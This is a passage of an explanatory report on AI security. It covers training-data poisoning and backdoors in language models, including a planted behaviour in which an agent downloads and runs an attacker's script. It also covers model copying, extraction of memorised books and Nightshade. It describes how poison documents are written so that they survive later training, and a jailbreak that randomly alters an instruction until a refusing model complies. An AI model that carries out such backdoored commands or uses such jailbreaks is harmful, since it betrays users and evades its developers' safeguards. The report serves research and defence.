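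0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. Getting 250 documents in would take nearly 200,000 attempts, and Graf and colleagues allow for anything from 100,000 to a million.

Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. On the same figures, an attacker who targeted only pages with comments would need about 6,300 attempts. This assumes every site accepts the comment, but some require a login or block automated posting.

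### How many documents are enough

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. Researchers had usually measured poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%, which for a large model means an enormous number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number would be enough.

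The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training text. Including repeats and some runs with more or fewer tokens per weight, they trained 72 models.

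Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned this harmless behaviour would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the output had visibly broken down.

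The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The result was similar in a test on a later stage of training. The researchers trained an existing model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

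If the number is constant, large models are easier targets than people had assumed, because the attacker's work stays the same while developers collect text from more and more places. In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, Sackley used the study to argue that attention had gone to the wrong place. He compares the focus on bias audits and fairness dashboards to polishing the taps while largely ignoring the pipes.

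The study does not show that 250 documents could make a commercial assistant do something dangerous. Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and Anthropic notes that earlier work had found it harder to teach a model to write insecure code or bypass its safeguards. The leading commercial models are also far larger than 13 billion weights. The study's pretrained models never went through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training might weaken a backdoor, as further training on clean text slowly did in one of the study's tests.

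Anthropic adds that the number of documents was never the attacker's main difficulty, because someone who could guarantee that one page would be included in the training data could make that page longer.

### Backdoors that survive later training

A year later, a team that included some of the same researchers tested a dangerous behaviour and added the training missing from the earlier study. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to train each one as an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was to download a script from the attacker's address and run it, so the attacker could change the script at any time without touching the model again.

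The researchers tried two ways of writing the poison. Some documents were invented conversations in which the user mentions the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. Others looked like ordinary texts, such as notes on a software change, and stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command. The factual statements worked far better. One possible explanation is that later training overwrites a learned pattern of replies but does not correct false information the model has learned. These texts are also harder to filter out of training data, because they contain no conspicuous chat format to search for.

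They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on a targeted company's computers without the attacker putting it there. The table gives the results when factual statements made up 0.1% of the pretraining text. A prompt counts as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 tries produced the command.

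| Size of model | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting 32 tries as one makes sense for an attacker who expects to reach many users, but it overstates the danger to someone who makes a single request. The strong results also needed about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as in the 2025 study. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. So a backdoor can survive clean training and cause real damage, but nobody has shown that a few hundred documents are enough for this. The experiment also could not test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as training data grow, because every model trained on the same amount of text.

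Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping less of the poisoning's effect after they were trained to follow instructions. The planted comments praised one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. After pretraining, a poisoned model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the praised company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Training it to follow instructions shrank that gap from 19 percentage points to less than three. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the largest two kept under 15%.

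The two results may differ because they concern different behaviours. The training data contains plenty of other text about which cars are better, but nothing else about a link between a strange trigger and a malicious command. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also found that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training as well as with size, though it measured damage to ordinary text prediction rather than a backdoor.

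Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. The documents from the 2025 study would probably not survive rewriting, but the factual statements that Hu and colleagues used might.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoored model passes ordinary tests, however often they are repeated, because the tests don't contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. The finished agents never produced the malicious command on a standard set of ordinary requests.

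A tester could instead try possible triggers one by one. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights and tried this on some of them. They put the real trigger in a list with about 24,000 random tokens and ranked the list by how often each entry produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases.

The test was easier than a real defender's task, because a defender can't be sure the trigger is on her list. If the trigger were a phrase of three tokens, she would have to try about 14 trillion combinations of the same 24,000 tokens. In some models, the ranking also meant little because almost any token worked. One model was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, but 97% of the random tokens made it label them safe. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such a model as suspect even if nobody finds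 the trigger.

Some backdoors have no fixed trigger phrase to search for. One such backdoor made a model disparage a famous person whenever he came up in conversation. *You Are the Trigger* describes others that respond to fragments scattered through a conversation, or that appear only when someone trains the model further. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), a poisoned model that writes code can produce insecure code in normal use, without any trigger.

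Checking users' prompts is no easier. In *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), the only useful scanner flagged 70% of prompts in which an attacker had replaced letters with lookalike characters, but at most 6% of those in which the attacker had inserted ordinary words.

The most practical detector so far, published by Microsoft in February 2026, uses three patterns in how poisoned models behave. These models memorise the poisoned training data unusually well, and often repeat pieces of it when prompted with the formatting marks that structure a chat. A trigger also draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much less random. Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole, so the scanner doesn't have to guess it exactly.

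*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, where the trigger produced a fixed response, the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in ten would still raise no false alarms about a quarter of the time, but it would raise many in a repository with thousands of models.

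The scanner needs access to the model's weights, was tested only on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and works less well when the trigger leads to varied output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional world. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, though Microsoft's prompting method might have drawn out more.

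A backdoor is much easier to detect and suppress once its trigger is known. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), patterns inside models with 1 and 8 billion weights distinguished triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, and switching off some of these patterns suppressed the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites monitors that could detect when a test model was about to misbehave, even without information about its trigger. An employer can therefore screen a small downloaded model for simple backdoors, but nobody can certify that a large one is free of them.

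### Files, libraries and connectors

The older problem is malicious code in downloaded models. Many developers used to share models in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that the computer runs while loading the file. An attacker could therefore take control of an employer's computer before the model had processed any CVs. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, and scanners can check older files for malware.

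Attackers can also target the libraries that run a model, and *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* counts such attacks among the general threats that AI shares with other software. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the public index of Python software. The test version of PyTorch, a library that much of the AI industry uses, needed a package of the same name from PyTorch's own index, but the installer gave priority to the public index. For about five days, Linux users who installed the test version with that installer received the attacker's package, which could collect files and login keys and send them out. The stable version was unaffected. PyTorch's developers renamed their package and reserved the old name. The attack did not depend on AI, and the same trick had already worked on other software.

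Agents use connectors, small programs that link a model to services such as email. In September 2025, the firm Koi Security reported that an unofficial connector for the email service Postmark had worked properly for several versions before it began secretly copying every message to an outside address. Malicious updates are an old method of attack, but connectors also create a new one, because the model reads the connector's description and an attacker can put a prompt injection there.

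Tampered weights are a new problem. An attacker can download a popular model, train a backdoor into it and upload the result as an improved version. Hughes and colleagues used fewer than 3,000 examples to train each kind of backdoor. AI News notes that the high cost of training encourages companies to reuse models from public repositories, so one compromised model could reach many companies. The model file could contain the backdoor even if it were in a safe format and free of malware.

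### What a signature proves

Software companies rely heavily on records to protect their supply chains. A publisher computes a hash of a file, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A provenance record documents how the publisher built the product and from what, and a component list names the libraries in the product. An employer with a complete list could have found out within minutes whether its assistant used the malicious torchtriton.

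These records are useful for models as well, because a signature would expose a copy that someone had altered after release. But if a developer unknowingly trained a model on poisoned pages and then signed it, the signature would be valid even though the model had a backdoor.

Signed software can be malicious too. In 2020, intruders at the software company SolarWinds added their own code to an update before the company signed it, and thousands of customers installed it. Investigators could take the update apart and work out what the added code did. They could not do the same with a model, because nobody can identify a backdoor by reading the weights. Even with a complete record of the training data, an investigator who found 100 poisoned documents would not know whether they had worked, since in the 2025 study 100 failed and 250 succeeded.

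Carlini and colleagues recommended that the maintainers of image datasets publish a hash for every picture so that users could detect substitutions. Six of the ten datasets they studied now do so. The check also rejects pictures that a website has innocently resized. A matching hash shows only that a picture hasn't changed since the maintainer first collected it, so the same check on text would pass a poisoned comment that was already on the page. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to text from pages where anyone can post, which uses the source of a text to estimate its risk without assuming that any source is safe.

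Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's actions before it carries them out. If a person has to approve any command that downloads and runs a script, the attack can fail whatever the trigger was. But as with prompt injection, limits on actions would not stop a backdoor that only adds 20 points to the scores of certain CVs.

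## Model copying and training-data extraction as security and property disputes

Attackers can extract information from an AI system as well as insert hidden text or poisoned data. An attacker might copy the model inside a recruiting assistant, or make it reproduce passages from its training data. Security staff see both as failures of confidentiality, while lawyers see them as disputes over contract and copyright. The two groups often rely on the same technical evidence.

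### Stolen weights and imitated models

A model can cost tens of millions of dollars to train, but its weights are just numbers in a file. CSET suggested in 2023 that protecting this file might not be very hard, because companies already know how to encrypt valuable data and restrict who can open it. That may be optimistic, because the servers that run the model need the weights in usable form, and an insider or a well-funded intruder could try to steal them from there.

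Someone can extract a model by querying it, without breaking into the system that runs it. Suppose an employer has a scoring program that multiplies ten facts about an applicant by ten secret weights, adds a constant and displays the total. A rival enters zero for every fact and learns the constant. He then enters 1 for the first fact and zero for the rest, subtracts the constant, and has the first weight. After doing the same for the other nine facts, he has an exact copy from eleven queries. If the program displayed only "interview" or "reject", he would learn much less from each answer and need many more queries.

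Nobody can work out the billions of weights in a large language model this way, so a copier trains a substitute. The copier writes prompts covering the desired skills, sends them to the original model, discards the bad answers, and trains another model to give the remaining answers to the same prompts. Developers also use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

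A copied model can be good but is seldom exact. It learns mainly about the subjects the copier asked about, so a million answers about programming teach it little about employment law. A small model may lack the capacity to imitate a large one. The copier usually sees only one answer to each prompt, whereas the original developer can train on the probability of every possible token. The copy also picks up the original's mistakes, unless the copier can recognise and remove them.

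CSET considers limits on each user's queries an imperfect defence against model copying, because a copier may need relatively few outputs. These limits are even weaker if the copier can pose as thousands of users.

### The accusations of February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of extracting Claude's abilities to improve their own models. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

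| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the laboratories went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' prompts with those of unrelated customers. Across the three campaigns, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach.

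Some of the prompts could help overcome the limits on a copy's quality. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives a copy much more to learn from than the answer alone. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against set criteria. A laboratory can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that its model learns from its own attempts as well as from Claude's.

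Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, shared payment methods and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This would be strong evidence of deliberate copying, but Anthropic published only totals and descriptions, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also competes with the three laboratories, and it used the accusation to argue for American restrictions on chip exports.

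According to the policy journal Just Security, Anthropic was one of three American developers that reported large-scale extraction that month, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

Anthropic claims that its rivals' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on extraction, but it doesn't measure the effect. DeepSeek, whose success had most alarmed American commentators, accounted for less than 1% of the alleged exchanges. A few well-chosen answers can improve a model more than many routine ones, so the low share doesn't prove the effect was small. It remains unclear how much of DeepSeek's progress came from its own engineering.

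### Breach of security, breach of contract or lawful learning

The most obvious reply to the accusation is that distillation is common in the industry. Anthropic itself calls the technique widely used and legitimate, and Fortune (2026) contrasted the accusation with "industry standard practice". Fortune also described Anthropic as alleging a violation of corporate law, but in its post Anthropic cites no law, only its terms of service and regional restrictions.

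If Anthropic's account is accurate, breach of contract is the easiest claim to establish, because the laboratories used false accounts to get a service Anthropic had refused to sell them, for a purpose its terms prohibited. Enforcing the contract is harder, because closing one account achieves little when a reseller has thousands more.

Copyright is less certain to help. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open legal question whether anyone can hold copyright in what a model generates. AI developers also argue in copyright cases that training on other people's work is fair use, an American exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A developer who wins that argument will find it harder to describe learning from a model's answers as theft. Even if the developer has no copyright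 in the answers, it has a contract with its customers, whereas a novelist has copyright in her book but usually no contract with the developer.

Whether anyone breached security is less clear. Nobody is alleged to have entered Anthropic's computers or seen Claude's weights, and each answer went to an account that had asked for it. But if the asset is the model's ability rather than the file that holds it, someone can copy something valuable by collecting millions of individually harmless answers. Vendors seem to accept this view, since nearly all the disclosure policies in Piao and colleagues' survey that named model extraction accepted reports of it.

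Treating model copying as a security problem is useful mainly because it leads to defences that do not need a court. Anthropic looks for similar prompts from many coordinated accounts, shares signs of extraction with other companies, and has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. This looks difficult, because clear, well-reasoned answers help people for much the same reasons that they help train models.

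### Measuring what a model has memorised

A model has memorised a passage from its training data if it can reproduce that passage. The standard test takes 100 tokens from a training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. The result is only yes or no, although a model might produce the passage on one attempt and not the next.

Cooper and colleagues therefore calculated the probability of the correct continuation. They multiplied the probability that the model assigned to each of the 50 tokens, given everything before it:

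p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if a model gave each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90%, the probability of producing the whole passage would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extractable if that overall probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

A passage would almost never reach that threshold by chance, even though the threshold sounds low. In a novel published after the tested models were trained, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations fell short by at least about 13 orders of magnitude.

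The researchers tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download, repeating the test every ten characters through each book. The table shows how much of two books lay within passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. Llama is Meta's family of models, and Pythia is an older research model.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
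| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

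Llama 3.1 70B could also reproduce nearly all of the Harry Potter book in order when the researchers gave it only the first few words of the first chapter. But it had memorised little of most books, as with *Sandman Slim*. It had memorised only about 0.6% of passages in a random sample from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. A company can cite an average like that to support its claim that memorisation is a rare fault, but the average hides the few books that the model has memorised almost completely.

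Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was a plaintiff in a copyright case against Meta. The study by Cooper and colleagues would have given J.K. Rowling much better evidence than it gave him. They conclude that such differences make it harder for one group of authors to sue on behalf of all the others.

### Whole books from commercial models

Those tests used models without the safeguards of a commercial service. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each the opening words of a book and told it to continue the text exactly.

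Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak that makes random changes to the instruction, such as shuffling its words or replacing letters with symbols, until one version works. They then repeatedly asked for more. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book.

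| Model | Versions of the instruction needed | Share of the book extracted | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No jailbreak | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No jailbreak | 70.3% | $8.16 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures are not a ranking. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter because a safeguard worked, and it may still have memorised the rest. The book is also an extreme case. Most attempts across the 13 books tested recovered 10% or less, even though Llama had memorised most of those books well. All four models have newer successors, which may behave differently.

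Ahmed and colleagues handled a copyright finding as if it were a software flaw. They reported it to the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days, the usual period in security research, before publishing. At the end of that period, their method still worked on some of the systems.

### Private text and published text

Suppose the seller of a recruiting assistant trained its model on old CVs. Someone who knew the first lines of one CV could give them to the assistant and ask it to continue, as the researchers did with novels. If the assistant produced the applicant's address and employment history, that would be a failure of confidentiality. The same result with a published novel would be evidence that the developer copied the novel, and perhaps that it is distributing copies, but it would reveal no secret because anyone can buy the book.

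The purpose of the test also affects how much a low probability of extraction matters. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if a passage takes thousands of prompts to extract, the practical risk to its copyright owner may be limited. This is less reassuring for an applicant whose address the model might reveal, because an attacker can automate thousands of prompts and needs the address only once. The attack is harder if the attacker can't tell a real address from an invented one, whereas a publisher can compare the output with the book.

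### Munich, London and New York

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, in its case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains that users could get the lyrics nearly word for word with simple requests, such as asking for a song's lyrics by title. OpenAI agreed that it had trained on the lyrics but argued that its models store statistical patterns rather than texts and that users are responsible for what they request.

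The court held that a set of numerical probabilities can be a copy if the model can produce recognisable lyrics from it. On this view, OpenAI infringed copyright both in the model's weights and in its answers. GEMA did not have to show where in the weights the lyrics were.

Cooper and colleagues' results partly support both sides. A model learns statistical patterns, as OpenAI said, but for a few texts the patterns are so specific that the model can reproduce the text. Whether that counts as a copy is a legal question.

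OpenAI has appealed, and Rhein-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte* reported on 31 July 2026 that there was still no final decision. That day, the same court ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno, but that ruling isn't final either.

Days before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, finding that the company's image generator did not store its training images. The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because Getty had no evidence comparable to the lyrics GEMA could show. According to the law firm Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law*, Getty seems to have been unable to show nearly identical output, and it withdrew its claim about training, so the London court did not decide that question.

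Evidence of extraction has also mattered in the United States. Ahmed and colleagues report that the first two US decisions found that training a language model can be fair use, within limits, and that neither group of plaintiffs had shown substantial extraction of their works.

When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it offered evidence that OpenAI's products had reproduced its articles. OpenAI replied in a court filing that the newspaper had paid someone to hack its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to produce the copies. The Times answered that it had only used the product to look for copies of its own work. In 2025 the judge allowed the main copyright claims to proceed.

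OpenAI's reply helps its copyright defence, because few readers would go to that much trouble to avoid a subscription. It is much less reassuring about security. If tens of thousands of attempts can extract a news article, a determined attacker might extract private information the same way. The word "hack" also fits poorly, because it suggests that someone took a victim's data, and the articles belonged to the Times.

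Suno made a similar argument in Munich, blaming the output on GEMA's elaborate prompts. According to DATEV's notice of the ruling, GEMA had entered the lyrics, the title and a musical style, but nothing about the melody or harmony. The notice adds that the developer, Suno, had itself bypassed a technical measure against downloading to collect the songs from YouTube.

### Nightshade

Some artists try to make their pictures harmful to train on, which is data poisoning by the data's owner. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that slightly alters an image so that a model trained on it learns the wrong thing.

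Image generators learn from captioned pictures. One common training collection has 600 million of them, but more than 92% of the nouns in its captions appear with fewer than 240,000 pictures each. An attacker who poisons the training data to corrupt how a model depicts dogs has to outweigh only the pictures related to dogs.

The crude method is to caption pictures of cats as dogs, which software can detect by comparing each picture with its caption. Nightshade starts with a real photograph of a dog, correctly captioned. An image generator converts a picture into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its content. If F is this conversion, x the photograph and δ the alteration, Nightshade looks for the δ that minimises

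‖F(x + δ) − F(cat)‖²

while keeping the alteration too small for people to notice. A person still sees a dog, but the model receives the features of a cat with the word "dog". In effect, Nightshade puts adversarial examples into the training data.

The researchers added 100 poisoned pictures to 100,000 ordinary ones and used them to update Stable Diffusion XL, a leading image generator of the time. When they asked for the poisoned subject, 85% of the results showed something else. Requests using closely related words, such as "puppy" for "dog", failed 76% of the time, but the poisoning hardly affected unrelated words. Poisoning 250 subjects at once damaged all the model's images.

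Those results came from a small update to a finished model. When the researchers trained a model from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose with the number of clean ones, staying at about 2% of the pictures related to the subject. At that rate, a subject with 240,000 related pictures would take about 4,800 poisoned ones. One artist is therefore unlikely to do much damage to a large new model, though thousands of artists who chose the same subject might. Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025) reports more than 8.8 million downloads of Nightshade and Glaze, a related program that hinders the imitation of an artist's style, though that figure doesn't show how many poisoned pictures have reached a model.

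Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a way to protect copyright. Artists can ask developers not to collect their work, but developers can ignore the request, and artists can't check whether they have. Altering the pictures to poison models trained on them makes ignoring the request more expensive. The researchers argue that if a developer learned to detect and discard the altered pictures, the artists' work would still be left out of training, as they had asked.

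That argument fails if the developer can clean the pictures instead. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) did this in *LightShed* by training a program on publicly available poisoned images. The University of Cambridge reports that LightShed detected Nightshade's alterations with 99.98% accuracy and removed them. By comparison, the filters that Shan and colleagues had tested reduced Nightshade's success rate by less than six percentage points. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that ordinary image-editing models, not just specialised tools, can defeat protective alterations in general. An artist who switches to a better protective program still can't protect the copies that developers have already collected.

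Nightshade meets Vassilev and colleagues' definition of an integrity violation because it deliberately makes a system work against its intended objectives. Ownership of the picture is not part of that definition. Tuovinen and Halunen also call Nightshade a poisoning attack, but point out that artists have no duty to cooperate with people who collect their work. Both descriptions can be right. Engineers training the model have to deal with the poison whatever its motive, since a vandal could use the same program on pictures of road signs. A user who asks for a dog and gets a cat may also have had no part in collecting the artist's work.

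### What a licence would leave unsecured

A developer that licenses a novel for training would still have to prevent extraction, because the publisher would be unlikely to want the model to reproduce it for free. The Munich court accepted that training data are hard to remove from a finished model, and Conventus Law suggests that complying with the court's ruling may require output filters as well as licences or retraining. Users may find ways around such filters. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused to continue a book when they allowed long replies, but not when they limited each reply to 250 tokens.

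A licence also binds only those who sign it. Someone who steals the weights gets every memorised book with them, and a rival that distils the model may never have dealt with a publisher. Publishers also cannot consent for job applicants. If the seller trained the recruiting assistant on old CVs, settling with every author and record company would not make an applicant's home address any harder to extract.

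## Where security conflicts with ethical aims

Security often supports other values, and ethics guidelines usually describe it that way. But a measure that protects the recruiting assistant can also prevent an applicant from getting an explanation or put a second copy of her CV in a log. Tuovinen and Halunen note that discussions of trade-offs between values in AI seldom include security. An employer who assumes that more security is always more ethical may overlook such harms to applicants.

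### Explanations that reveal too much

Suppose the assistant rejects an applicant and tells her that two more years of experience would have put her on the shortlist. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. It helps her decide what to do next and gives her grounds to object if the reason is bad. It also shows an attacker where the model's boundary between acceptance and rejection lies.

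An attacker can use that information for membership inference, working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about records they have trained on, so those records often lie further from the line. Membership can be sensitive in itself. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a model that detects a disease, where membership suggests that the person has it. If a company trained its assistant on past applicants, membership would show that someone had applied there, which might interest that person's current employer.

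Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, measured how much counterfactual explanations help an attacker work out whether a record was in a model's training data. They trained a model on 45% of a set of 14,980 brainwave records to predict whether a person's eyes were open or closed. The attacker used another 45% to train imitations of the model. Because the attacker knew which records had trained the imitations, he could use them to train another program to recognise training records, then use it on the real model. It was right 58% of the time without explanations and 77% with them.

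The researchers also tried differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record. At the strongest setting, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 82% on one dataset and from 100% to 40% on another. It is hard to tell how much protection this gave, because some attacks on the protected models were right only 26% of the time. That is worse than chance, and an attacker who noticed could have reversed every answer and been right 74% of the time.

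Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found that the danger varies widely. In one test on loan data, an attacker could identify about 5% of members while wrongly naming 1% of non-members as members. In several other tests in the same study, attacks did little better than chance.

Explanations can also make a model easier to copy. An attacker needed eleven queries to recover the ten secret weights in the scoring program described earlier. If the program also reported how much a small change in each fact would alter the score, one query would reveal all ten weights. Oksuz and colleagues cite an image classifier that an attacker could copy to 95% accuracy with ten explanations of this kind, or with 1,000 queries that returned only labels.

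An explanation may even reveal the personal data behind a decision. Suppose each year of experience adds 4 points to a score, the average applicant has 5 years, and an explanation shows that one applicant's experience earned her 12 points more than average. Anyone who obtains the explanation and knows how the program works can calculate that she has 5 + 12/4 = 8 years. Real models are usually more complicated, but Oksuz and colleagues describe researchers who inferred private inputs from explanations produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM services. Others inferred race or sex from explanations of a model that had never received that information, because other facts were correlated with it.

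Better design removes much of this conflict. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) clipped extreme values in explanations, masked parts of them and added noise. This reduced how much the explanations revealed about whether a record was in the training data by 46.5% to 95%, while their usefulness fell by no more than 3.3% on average. The tests covered only image models. Oksuz and colleagues found little mature research on explanations from language models, and warn that an attacker might average many noisy explanations to recover the original.

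A simpler option is for an employer to give each applicant one explanation of her own result and keep it confidential. Refusing to explain anything would protect less than it seems to, since an attacker can sometimes build approximate explanations from the scores alone. Tuovinen and Halunen see the problem more as a reason to defend explainable systems with particular care than as a trade-off, which seems right for hiring. An applicant who learns that a certificate is worth 15 points may falsely claim to have one, but the employer can ask to see it and still give honest reasons.

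### Who pays for adversarial training

Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist deliberately altered inputs, usually makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. The loss of accuracy is also greater for some classes of input than for others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The table shows the models' error rates on four of the classes.

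| Class | Unaltered images, ordinary training | Unaltered images, adversarial training | Attacked images, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The ordinary model got every attacked image wrong, so adversarial training improved accuracy under attack for all four classes. The improvement was smallest for cats, which also lost the most accuracy on unattacked images. Xu and colleagues explain this with a simplified case in which one class is compact and the other widely scattered. Adversarial training moves the dividing line towards the scattered class, which was already harder to classify, so more of its members end up on the wrong side.

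Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, examined 22 adversarially trained models and concluded that the more robust ones tend to treat classes less equally, but this depends on how inequality is measured. The gap between the best and worst protected classes does tend to grow with robustness. However, their results also include a version of the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, and by that measure the more robust models are generally more equal. The more robust models also usually protect the worst-off class better, so someone who cares most about that class could reasonably prefer the model with the larger gap.

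Later training methods reduce the unfairness. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) describes one that adjusts training for each class and improves protection for the least protected class without lowering the average.

The overall loss of accuracy has been harder to reduce. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports a method that beats the previous best by about half a point on unaltered images and 0.3 points on attacked ones. In the same paper, the older method lost 4.5 points on unaltered images and gained only 0.2 on attacked ones when it was trained against stronger attacks. Bunzel found that a system combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one did better, coming within 4.3 points of the best ordinary model, the smallest gap of the 98 models in its category.

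Some of the loss in accuracy may be unavoidable. According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), one explanation is that models rely on patterns that help them classify ordinary images but are easy for an attacker to alter. A model that learns to ignore these patterns loses useful information. If this explanation is right, a developer has to choose how much accuracy to give up for security.

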